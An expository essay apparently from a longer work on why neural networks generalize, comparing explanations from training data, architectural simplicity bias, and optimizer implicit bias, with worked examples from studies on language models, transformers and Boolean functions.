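If the task explains behavior, it should also predict behavior that would otherwise be surprising. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried this with large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which spend most of their training predicting the next word of Internet text. (R. Thomas McCoy also worked on the question-formation task.) A model that answers a question in effect looks for the output with the highest probability given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output with the highest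 value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is how probable the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. If a task has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second factor should make no difference. But a network only estimates these probabilities, and its estimates are rarely exactly zero. Suppose the first factor is 0.6 for the right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one, and the wrong answer is ten times as probable as text. The product of the two factors is then larger for the wrong answer, by 2 to 0.6. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models calculated the two factors, not that they do.

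They predicted that models would do worse when the correct output is improbable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant, and that improbable inputs would have a weaker effect. They also expected models to do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones. To test this, they gave eleven tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their probable sentences came from a news site. For a less probable set, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and for the least probable set, they also shuffled the words. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

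| Task | What varied | Accuracy, probable or common version | Accuracy, improbable or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode text in a simple cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

The ciphers shift each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, but a shift of 12 is rare. One sentence with a shift of 12 decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent English but has little to do with the message. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of words correctly in a separate test, so ignorance of spelling does not explain such errors.

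In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step as well as to predict the next word. Its accuracy at decoding a cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. Task rarity had a much weaker effect. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, although it generated far more hidden reasoning text for the rarer task. When the researchers made the tasks harder, a clear gap in accuracy appeared, and o1 was much better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse order. These 2024 scores don't show how often current models fail, but the pattern fits the theory, because training on reasoning improved reasoning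 while the effects of next-word prediction remained.

The work by McCoy and colleagues is probably the best evidence that the task shapes behavior in unexpected places, since they predicted the errors from the training objective before looking for them. But the predictions concern which problems are harder and depend on the network being imperfect. A network with exact probabilities would decode an improbable sentence as well as a probable one. McCoy and colleagues also include the architecture when they describe the problem a model has to solve, and they do not expect goals to explain every property of these models.

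### When the vocabulary grows

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested the influence of data by changing it. They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on short sequences of arbitrary symbols called tokens. Each sequence begins with an example of the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and the model has to complete the pattern. If the tokens were words, "dog cup cup pen hat" would continue with "hat", and "dog cup dog pen hat" with "pen".

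In the most biased version of the training data, half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A model could then get every training sequence right either by comparing the third token with the first two or by learning each token's usual role and looking up the third one. To test which method a model had learned, Li and Webb reversed the roles at test, so that looking up the usual role gave the wrong answer. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did very well on ordinary sequences but failed on the reversed ones. Models trained with much larger vocabularies got the reversed sequences right as well. Li and Webb found the same pattern in a plain network with no attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate tokens to one another.

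They also changed the models' internal activity at the third token from what is typical of one pattern to what is typical of the other, and measured how often the answer switched accordingly (the "flip rate"). A high flip rate suggests that the model represents the roles A and B separately from the particular tokens. In training without biased roles, the flip rate was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, raising the number of patterns from two to ten increased the flip rate from 5% to 95%.

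Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data, rather than the architecture, is the main cause. Their experiments show that the data have a large effect, but the reversed-role test shows why data alone cannot be the whole explanation. In fully biased training, looking up roles and comparing tokens give the same answers on every training sequence, however large the vocabulary. With a larger vocabulary, the network can still use the lookup, but it has to learn thousands of separate associations to do so, while the comparison stays the same. This favors the comparison only if the network learns one general rule more easily than thousands of particular ones, which is an inductive bias.

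An experiment in Li and Webb's appendix supports this reading. On the version with 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy first leveled off, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A much smaller two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy leveled off. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the solution based on token statistics. In that case, network size and training length decided which solution a network had on the same task.

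### Why the loss cannot break a tie

Suppose that two functions, f and g, give the same output on every training input. The average loss depends only on those outputs, so it is the same for both functions, whatever the choice of loss or the difficulty of the task. More data from the same source will not distinguish them if they agree on everything that the source can produce. Developers often add a penalty for large parameters, which can favor one of the two, but that preference comes from the developers rather than the data.

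Simon's account allows that a system's inner workings can affect its behavior under unusual conditions. Under ordinary traffic, a bridge behaves simply as a level surface, and we learn about its materials only when someone overloads it. Simon also notes that very different inner systems often do the same job, as weight-driven and battery-driven clocks do. For a trained network, ordinary traffic corresponds to inputs like the training data. Networks with many different inner workings can succeed on those inputs, and an input unlike the training data can reveal which kind a network has.

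### One example in a million

Exact ties are an extreme case. More often, a dataset may contain some evidence that separates two rules, but very little. If one example in a million separates them, the probability that 100,000 independent examples include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

More than nine out of ten datasets of this size would contain no such example. A dataset needs about three million examples to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

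Even when the training data includes a separating example, it barely changes the average loss. Let the loss on each example be the natural logarithm of 1 over the probability that the network gives to the correct output. Suppose there are 100,000 examples, and only one separates the right rule from the wrong one. On that example, a network with the right rule gives the correct output a probability of 99%, for a loss of about 0.01. A network with the wrong rule gives it 1%, for a loss of about 4.61. If the two networks do equally well on the other examples, their average losses differ by only 0.000046. The network with the wrong rule could match the other's average loss by raising its probability for the correct output on those other examples from 90% to about 90.004%.

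Collecting more data from the same source doesn't raise the proportion of examples that separate the right rule from the wrong one. A trillion examples would include about a million of them, which would add only about 0.000005 to the wrong rule's average loss. With enough training, a large network might still fit them, but it could do so by treating them as exceptions. In the question-formation task, for instance, a network could memorize the right question for one sentence about zebras that don't dance and keep moving the first auxiliary everywhere else.

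### What broader data can fix

Defenders of the task-first view can reply that developers should collect broader data. If 1% of the cat and dog photos had a yellow pixel, the reversing rule would get all of those wrong. With the same probabilities as before, its average loss would be higher by about 0.046, which is ten thousand times the difference made by one example in a million. Language models learn from very varied text, and changing the mix of training sentences can shift which grammar rule a network learns. Many ambiguities that seem fundamental in a small experiment may therefore never arise for a model with broad enough training.

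That reply works only for the inputs that the new data cover, where all the functions that still fit must agree. By the counting argument, those functions are still evenly split on each remaining input, and there are usually a great many of these. For example, thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether a particular pixel is red, can combine in 2³⁰ ways, which is more than a billion, so a dataset of 100 million examples covers at most about 9% of the combinations. To handle the rest, a network has to treat some features as irrelevant or combine them in some regular way, and learners can differ in how they do this.

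Developers can choose the new examples carefully instead of covering everything, but then they have to guess in advance which wrong rule the network might learn. Moving the coin around during training would have shown the agent that the reward depended on the coin rather than its location, but the developers would first have had to notice that the coin was always in the same place.

### How far the task explains behavior

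The task and data explain whatever all the low-loss functions have in common. This includes most of a network's ordinary successes, as well as structural failures such as the reliance on surgical ink, which the most accurate functions share. If a network learned to tell cats from dogs on photos with red pixels, the task explains why it gets those photos right, but not why it computes x rather than x XOR y. The value of the explanation therefore depends on which alternative one has in mind.

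One way to find out how much of a behavior comes from the task is to train networks with different architectures and optimizers on the same data, much like sending different creatures across Simon's beach. If the networks behave alike off-distribution, the data are a good explanation for practical purposes, although the networks may still share a bias. Li and Webb's transformers and attention-free networks behaved alike on the reversed sequences. But their two-layer and 12-layer transformers reached high accuracy on the same task through different internal mechanisms, and that difference must come from the networks or from how they learned.

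## The view that architecture favors certain functions

Researchers can study what an architecture contributes without training the network. They set its parameters to random numbers, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many times. A few simple functions turn up repeatedly, whereas an architecture that favored no function would produce all of them about equally often. Some researchers think this imbalance explains much of how trained networks treat new inputs.

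### The prior over functions

The prior over functions, written P(f), is the share of random parameter settings for which the network computes the function f. If 300 out of 10,000 random settings give a network that always answers "no", the prior of that function is about 3%. The prior depends on the architecture and on how researchers draw the random parameters, for example how large the weights can be.

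In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue that this prior is the basic reason large networks generalize. Suppose two functions fit the training data and one has a prior a thousand times larger. Drawing random parameters until the network fits the data would then produce that function a thousand times as often as the other. Gradient descent doesn't search this way, and whether it finds the same functions is a separate question.

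They apply a general bound on how probable a complex function can be:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the upper bound on P(f). Changing b raises or lowers the bound for every f.

The bound uses the same kind of code as before, in which more probable objects get shorter descriptions. Anyone who knows the architecture can in principle compute P and build such a code. A function with a high prior must therefore have a short description, apart from the fixed length needed to describe the architecture. The bound is useful only if the architecture is much easier to describe than a typical function, which is true of ordinary networks.

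Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't prove that a network has a bias, since a learner that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. Showing a bias requires measuring the prior, which in turn requires a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. They list the function's outputs in a fixed order and apply the Lempel-Ziv method, which is also the basis of common file compression. The method scans the list from left to right and adds each new pattern to a dictionary. A list that repeats 0101 throughout needs far fewer entries than an irregular one.

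### Seven yes-or-no inputs

Seven yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so a function with a yes-or-no output is a list of 128 answers. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings for a small network that can compute almost all of them. The frequencies closely followed a rule in which the rth most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function therefore has a prior probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. If the rule holds for every function, the priors range over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation, since a sample of ten billion can't show anything much rarer than one in ten billion.

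Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used the seven-input system to study how such a prior affects generalization. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions, about 18 quintillion, that fit the training examples perfectly. A learner that picked among these at random did no better than chance on the test inputs, as expected from the counting argument.

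Simple functions are greatly outnumbered. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so there are about a million at K = 20 and about 10³⁰ at K = 100. Even a learner that considers each complex function unlikely may end up with one because there are so many. But if each function has a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the total for each level of complexity is

2ᴷ × 2⁻ᴷ = 1

The two effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to be simple as complex. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat distribution of complexity in networks with an ordinary weight scale.

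An example shows why this is enough for learning. Suppose the true function has complexity 20 and so a weight of 2⁻²⁰. An unrelated function matches all 64 training labels with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Across 128 levels of complexity, the unrelated functions that fit by luck have a total weight of about 128 × 2⁻⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁵⁷, which is negligible next to 2⁻²⁰. The other functions that fit the labels and carry comparable weight differ from the true one on only a few inputs, so they make few mistakes.

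A small change in how fast the prior falls would break this cancellation. If the prior fell slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the total weight at complexity K would be 2^(0.1K), and functions of complexity 120 would together get 1,024 times as much weight as those of complexity 20.

### Weakening the bias

Simple priors and good generalization could go together for some other reason, so Mingard and colleagues looked for a way to change the prior and observe the effect. This is difficult in networks that use ReLU, the most common activation function. An activation function is the fixed function a neuron applies to its weighted sum, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Changing the size of the random weights barely affects a ReLU network's prior, but it has a large effect when the network uses tanh, an S-shaped activation function that squeezes every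 number into the range from −1 to 1.

Researchers built tanh networks with ten layers and raised the scale of the random starting weights from 1 to 8. At a scale of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions grows with complexity, and the bias was too weak to offset that growth, so most random networks computed complex functions.

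After training to zero error on the 64 examples, the networks with the larger weight scale did significantly worse on simple targets. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. Over 1,000 runs for each target, the networks with a scale of 1 most often learned a function simpler than the true one, while those with a scale of 8 typically learned one that was too complex. Larger starting weights also led to more test errors on two standard image collections of handwritten digits and small color photos, respectively.

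In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. Once the limit was high enough to allow the true function, raising it further made little difference to the networks with the strong bias, which rarely learned the more complex functions it allowed. The random learner's errors grew steadily as the limit rose.

These experiments change the bias while keeping the data and the number of neurons the same, so they are much better evidence than a correlation. But they don't fully separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimizer, because the scale of the starting weights also determines where gradient descent begins.

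### Predicting what trained networks learn

If the prior matters as much as this view claims, it should predict the results of training. A function either fits a given training set or doesn't, so Bayes' rule removes the functions that don't fit and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Mingard and colleagues averaged over many training sets of size m. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on one input in 128 fits them all about 61% of the time, while one that is wrong on a quarter of inputs does so about once in 100 million times.

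There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so they grouped the functions by complexity:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)ᵐ

P(K) is the measured share of random networks with complexity K. The average covers the five most accurate functions found at that complexity. The first factor comes only from the network and the second only from the data, so neither involves the optimizer.

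They compared the prediction with networks trained from 1,000 random starting points by a variant of gradient descent that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong. For three target functions, several training set sizes and both weight scales, the prediction captured the main features of the complexity of the functions the networks learned. Using one function or fifty at each level, instead of five, made little difference. This is impressive for such a rough calculation. But it predicts only how complex the learned function will be, so it can't distinguish between two rules of the same complexity that disagree on new inputs.

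### Activation functions and the "Neural Redshift"

Not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave many architectures random weights and recorded their outputs over a regular grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of each network's output by how rapidly it varies across the grid, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed.

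ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. Networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions computed much more complex ones as depth or weights increased. Two standard components of modern networks limited this complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's internal numbers to a standard size, stopped large weights from raising it, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept it low at any depth. Multiplying internal signals together, as transformers do in attention, raised complexity. The number of neurons in a layer had no effect. The name "Neural Redshift" refers to the low frequencies that most popular architectures favor, by analogy with the shift of light toward red.

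Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless.

The preference carried over to trained networks. In one task, a network received several whole numbers and had to decide whether the remainder of their sum divided by M was in the lower half of the possible values. With a smaller M, the answer changes more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the task with M = 10, but with M = 7 and M = 4 they failed on new inputs even though they could fit the training data perfectly. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions when the researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for the harder versions.

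A second experiment used ambiguous data. Each picture showed a handwritten digit next to a colored band, and both the digit and the intensity of the color predicted the label. After training, the researchers randomized one clue at a time to find out which one the network relied on. With tanh, sine and bell-shaped activation functions, a small constant led networks to rely on the color, which is the simpler rule. A medium constant gave the best performance on the digit. The training data was the same in each case, so something about the network determined which clue it relied on.

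These results also help answer the doubt about starting weights. Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased toward simple ones, and the network didn't end up with a complex solution. They conclude that the initial and final complexity both come from the architecture, and that the first doesn't cause the second. They think ReLU and similar components became popular partly because they suit real data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) goes further and describes today's bias as the product of trial and error, largely on vision tasks.

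The activation function also determines what a network does far from its data. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, and beyond the last training example it continues the last piece. *Exactness at Inference* illustrates this with networks trained on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3. The ReLU and sigmoid networks both fitted this range almost exactly. Outside it, a ReLU network that has learned the slope near the edge continues along roughly 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36. The sigmoid network, whose activations level off for large inputs, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

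### Transformers and low sensitivity

For transformers, much of the research measures simplicity by sensitivity. For an input of n bits, the sensitivity of f at x is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped:

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits whose flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs. A function that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Parity, which indicates whether the number of 1s is even, has the maximum average sensitivity of n, the number of input bits, because flipping any bit changes the output.

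*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory. With large random weights, transformers computed functions with much lower sensitivity than LSTMs did. With the starting weights engineers normally use, both had low sensitivity and the difference was smaller.

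They then trained both on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Random labels follow no rule, so how the networks behave on other strings reflects their bias. When both fitted all the labels, the transformers had learned less sensitive functions.

Low-sensitivity rules often use few features, and Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, designed an experiment to separate the two properties. Each training sequence contained two perfect clues to its label: a special token that occurred only with that label, and a majority among a larger group of common tokens. In one version, the special token appeared three times and the majority was 3 to 2. Changing one token can overturn that majority but can't remove all three special tokens, so the special-token rule is less sensitive. In the other version, the special token appeared once and the majority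 was 12 to 5, so the majority rule is less sensitive.

At test, the researchers replaced the special tokens with those of the opposite label. Accuracy fell to zero in the first version, where relying on the special token was the less sensitive rule, and stayed high in the second, where it was not. The model had therefore learned the less sensitive rule each time, a clear case of a network resolving an ambiguity by a measurable property of the rules. But the model was a single attention layer, and the researchers did not compare it with another architecture, so the experiment doesn't show that attention was responsible.

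Vasudeva and colleagues compared architectures on image and language tasks and found transformers less sensitive than convolutional networks and LSTMs. Bhattamishra and colleagues had not found that transformers learned less sensitive functions on two movie review datasets. Vasudeva and colleagues measured sensitivity by adding a little noise to one part of the input at a time, and their result on real data may depend on that choice.

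Theory also gives reasons to expect the preference. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function on long inputs must sit in a very steep part of the loss, where small changes to the parameters ruin the fit. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer drawn at random from the prior almost surely computes a function with many inputs at which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, and neither does the function that copies the first bit, although its average sensitivity is only 1. The parameter settings that compute either function at every length therefore have a total volume of zero.

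That theorem has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers to copy one bit of strings up to 700 bits long, and they learned to do so almost perfectly. The theorem also assumes that layer normalization omits the small constant that engineers add to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant included, Kövér and colleagues show that transformers of the kind they study can reliably compute only constant functions on inputs of unlimited length. Results about unlimited length can therefore rule out functions that real networks learn easily.

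A preference for low sensitivity can also lead to the wrong function. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on inputs with some bits flipped at random, then tested them on clean inputs. The transformers usually failed to recover arbitrary functions of a few bits, even when they predicted the noisy data about as well as possible. The function that best predicts noisy data is often less sensitive than the true one.

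### Recurrence, convolution and symmetry

Some architectural biases are more specific than a preference for simple functions, because the designers built in an assumption about the task. Recurrence is one example. To compute parity, a network that reads one bit at a time needs to remember only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that LSTMs easily learned the parity of all the bits in a 40-bit input, while transformers struggled.

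When the answer depended on the parity of just four of the 40 bits, the result was reversed. The transformers generalized well, while the LSTMs fitted all the training examples but did little better than chance on new ones. A network that reads the bits in order now also has to track its position to know which bits count. The researchers do not claim that the low-sensitivity bias explains the transformers' success here, and they say it is unclear why the LSTMs failed. Both architectures were trained on the same 30,000 examples, so the data can't explain the difference.

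Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern can be detected the same way anywhere in an image. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so if it detects an ear in one corner, it also detects the same ear in another corner, even if no training photo had an ear there. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each position and would have to learn from examples to detect the ear in both corners.

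A built-in symmetry gives a stronger guarantee, but only for the changes the designers had in mind. *Exactness at Inference* tests this with the function g(r) = 1/r², where r is a point's distance from the center. One set of networks calculated r exactly and then learned a function of it, so rotating the input could not affect the output. Ordinary networks received the point's coordinates instead. At angles absent from the training data, the rotation-invariant networks had an average error of 0.046, about the same as their 0.049 on familiar inputs. At new distances, their error was 4.88, about twice the ordinary networks' 2.42.

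The network removes the angle before its learned part begins, so that part never receives unfamiliar input just because an angle is new. The distance remains in the input, so at a new distance the network has to extrapolate like any other. Knowing that a function is the same in every direction gives no information about how it changes with distance.

The ordinary networks also agreed closely with one another at the new distances, although they were wrong. Their disagreement was only about 9% of their error, because they all extended straight lines in much the same way. Comparing them would therefore have given little warning of the error.

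### An attention choice that matters more off-distribution

Small changes to a modern architecture can have the same kind of effect. *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* examines the function that turns attention scores into weights on earlier tokens. Softmax, the usual choice, makes the weights add up to one, so more attention to one token means less for the others. A sigmoid sets each weight separately. The researchers trained language models of 124 million parameters on web pages, with twelve attention units ("heads") in each layer, and varied how many heads used each function. Within each of five runs, the models started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order.

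The table gives average perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which the model is undecided. Lower is better.

| Text | All softmax | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (held-out) | 21.26 | 21.79 |
| News | 24.47 | 24.81 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 152.92 |
| Computer code | 14.40 | 11.67 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.29 | 47.24 |
| Other scientific papers | 104.98 | 76.86 |

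The study covered 15 kinds of text, and no mixture was best on all of them. Softmax tended to do better on short, informal text and sigmoid on long, technical text. On web pages, the sigmoid model's perplexity was 2.5% higher than the softmax model's, while on the last group of scientific papers the softmax model's was 37% higher. The researchers suggest that a few words carry most of the information in a tweet, while a proof or a program depends on many earlier parts.

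A developer who chose by the held-out score would pick softmax and get the worse model for scientific papers. But the two models were not exactly tied in-distribution. The mixture that tied with softmax, with three sigmoid heads out of twelve, scored 100.84 on the scientific papers, much closer to softmax's 104.98. So the largest differences off-distribution came with small but real differences in-distribution.

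### Small systems and measures of complexity

The most exact evidence for the architectural view comes from networks with seven inputs. Nobody can list the functions of a large language model and count how often each turns up, and Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the data's part of their prediction even for small images. The evidence for larger systems is less direct. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that when a random convolutional network labeled 1,000 photos, the more probable labelings were also simpler. Teney and colleagues generated text from an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, and got repetitive sequences. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made the text simpler, and tanh or sine made it more complex, as in the small networks. These results make it plausible that large networks start with a similar bias, but not that the bias still determines what they do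 after long training on varied text. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalize at all, and they expect much of the recent progress in such models to come from biases that the optimizer adds.

The Boolean experiments also test a limited kind of generalization. The training and test inputs come from the same 128 possibilities, with no systematic difference between them. If every training photo has a red pixel, by contrast, a whole class of inputs is missing from training, namely photos without one.

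Another objection is that complexity depends on the description language, so a researcher could search for a measure that fits the results. Valle Pérez and colleagues partly answer this by showing that several measures give similar results, including the length of the shortest logical formula and two measures of sensitivity. But the measures do not always agree, and researchers keep proposing new ones. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) replaces average sensitivity because of that measure's drawbacks. The theorem by Kövér and colleagues relies on how sensitivity varies across inputs, because the average alone would not rule out a function that copies the first bit. A single measure of complexity also leaves out a lot. Teney and colleagues saw that different activation functions produce visibly different patterns that their measures missed, and some networks failed the remainder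 task no matter how the researchers adjusted the networks' complexity.

Even if researchers agree on how to measure simplicity, a preference for it may not settle the cases that matter most. Recognizing a cat from pixels takes a long computation, and reversing the answer when one pixel is yellow adds very little to it. Suppose the rule with the reversal is three bits longer than the sound rule, and the chance of learning a rule is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its length in bits. The rule with the reversal is then one-eighth as likely as the sound one. If these were the only two possible outcomes, training would produce it in one run out of nine on average.

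## The view that the optimizer's path decides

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ both start at zero. Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example exactly, since any pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 does.

If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the prediction minus 5, multiplied by the input (1, 2). Each step of gradient descent therefore changes w₂ twice as much as w₁, and the weights fit the example when they reach (1, 2). An optimizer that uses only the sign of each part of the gradient changes both weights by the same amount and stops at (5/3, 5/3). For a new input (2, −1), the first solution predicts 0 and the second predicts 5/3. The model, data, loss and starting point were the same, so the difference must come from the optimizer.

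### Small weights and wide margins

In any linear model trained this way from zero, gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Call its final weights w. Any other exact solution is w + v, where v leaves every training prediction unchanged and is therefore perpendicular to every training input. It must then be perpendicular to w too, and by Pythagoras

|w + v|² = |w|² + |v|²

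So gradient descent finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data, known as the minimum-norm solution. In the example, its length is about 2.24, compared with 2.36 for (5/3, 5/3). The sign-based optimizer finds the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, which is 5/3 here, compared with 2 for gradient descent. With several training examples, the sign-based optimizer doesn't always find such a solution, because the signs can change during training.

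The result also depends on the starting weights, because gradient descent ends at the exact solution closest to them. If an input is zero in every training example, the gradient for its weight is always zero, so both optimizers leave that weight at its starting value.

Which solution is "shortest" also depends on how the inputs are written. Suppose we record the second input in units half as large, which doubles its values. The training input becomes (1, 4) and the new input becomes (2, −2). Gradient descent now ends at (5/17, 20/17) and predicts about −1.76 for the new input instead of 0, although only the units have changed. Goodman raised the same difficulty about the choice of words, and it also arises for Kolmogorov complexity with the choice of programming language.

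Classifiers need a different result, because their usual loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it. The weights keep growing, so the result has to describe the direction they settle into. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) recounts the main theorems. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that if a linear model can separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The nearest examples matter most because the loss on a correctly classified example shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is the model's score for the correct class. An example with m = 5 affects the gradient about 150 times as much as one with m = 10. If all the weights double, the ratio rises to about 22,000.

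Adam, for years the default optimizer for large networks, has a different limit. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Without the averaging, only the gradient's sign would remain. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that Adam, used on a linear classifier with separable data, also maximizes a margin, but with the size of the weights measured by the largest weight instead of their overall length. If the only training example is the input (1, 2), labeled positive, the weights converge to the direction (1, 2) under gradient descent and (1, 1) under Adam. The two resulting classifiers put the input (3, −2) in opposite classes, with a score proportional to −1 for gradient descent and 1 for Adam.

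### Spectral bias

A very wide neural network can behave almost as if it were linear in its parameters, because each parameter barely moves during training. Treating the network as linear in this way is called the neural tangent kernel approximation. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to derive spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying parts of a function first.

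Let e be the list of the network's errors on the training examples, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. With squared error and very small steps, gradient descent changes the parameters at the rate −Jᵀe. The outputs change at J times that rate, so

de/dt = −JJᵀe = −Ke

The table K is the kernel. Its entry for two examples is large if changing the parameters to raise the output on one also raises it on the other. The approximation treats K as constant. We can then split the errors into components, each a pattern across the examples that K only multiplies by a number λ, and each component shrinks independently:

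error at time t = starting error × e^(−λt)

At t = 5, a component with λ = 1 has 0.7% of its error left, while one with λ = 0.01 still has 95% and reaches 0.7% only at t = 500. Slowly varying patterns usually have large λ and rapidly varying ones have small λ, so the network learns the broad shape of a function long before its fine detail.

Nasim Rahaman and colleagues documented this in 2019, as did a separate group led by Xu. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiments, in which researchers trained networks by gradient descent and repeatedly split the remaining error into its frequencies. The low-frequency error disappeared much faster than the high-frequency error. Later work found that some high-frequency error often remained even after the loss had almost stopped falling.

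Spectral bias also affects which function the network computes once it fits the data exactly. Under the approximation, the minimum-norm result applies again, and gradient descent picks the function that fits with the smallest total of

(size of component)² / λ

A component with λ = 0.01 therefore counts 100 times as much as an equally large one with λ = 1. Among functions that fit equally well, the network favors the smoothest by this measure.

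Ghosh and colleagues tested this preference on a physics problem where the loss constrains the answer very little. They wanted to find correlation functions, which describe how strongly quantities at different points in a physical system are related. They gave the network a symmetry equation linking the function's value at z to its value at 1 − z, its behavior near zero, and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions satisfy these constraints, because adding any suitably symmetric bump that vanishes at the known point keeps the loss at zero.

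Even so, small networks with two or three hidden layers came within a few percent of the physical answer in every system the researchers tried. These results were usually averaged over 100 training runs. The networks succeeded because the physical functions are unusually smooth, which three separate measures mostly confirmed. Fitting polynomials with a penalty on rapid variation also worked but, unlike the networks, required the researchers to choose the strength of the penalty.

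### How architecture and optimizer combine

The architecture determines the values of λ. Ghosh and colleagues report that for ReLU networks λ falls as a power of the component's number k, while for smooth activation functions such as tanh it falls exponentially. If λ falls as 1/k², the hundredth component learns 10,000 times more slowly than the first. If λ halves from each component to the next, the hundredth learns about 6 × 10²⁹ times more slowly. In the physics problem, ReLU networks gave less smooth functions and worse answers. This need not conflict with the finding by Teney and colleagues that tanh networks compute more complex functions than ReLU networks. They saw that difference as depth or weights increased, while the kernel result concerns very high frequencies, where the kinks in a ReLU function matter most.

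Depth changes λ too. Take a chain of L equal weights w that multiplies its input by each weight in turn, and train it on a single example with input 1. Adding up the squared effects of the weights gives

λ = L × w^(2(L−1))

For w = 0.5, λ is 1 with one layer, 0.5 with two and about 0.19 with three. For w = 1.5, the values are 1, 4.5 and about 15. In a real network, each extra layer likewise adds its parameters to the sum and multiplies the effects of earlier parameters by its weights and the slope of its activation function.

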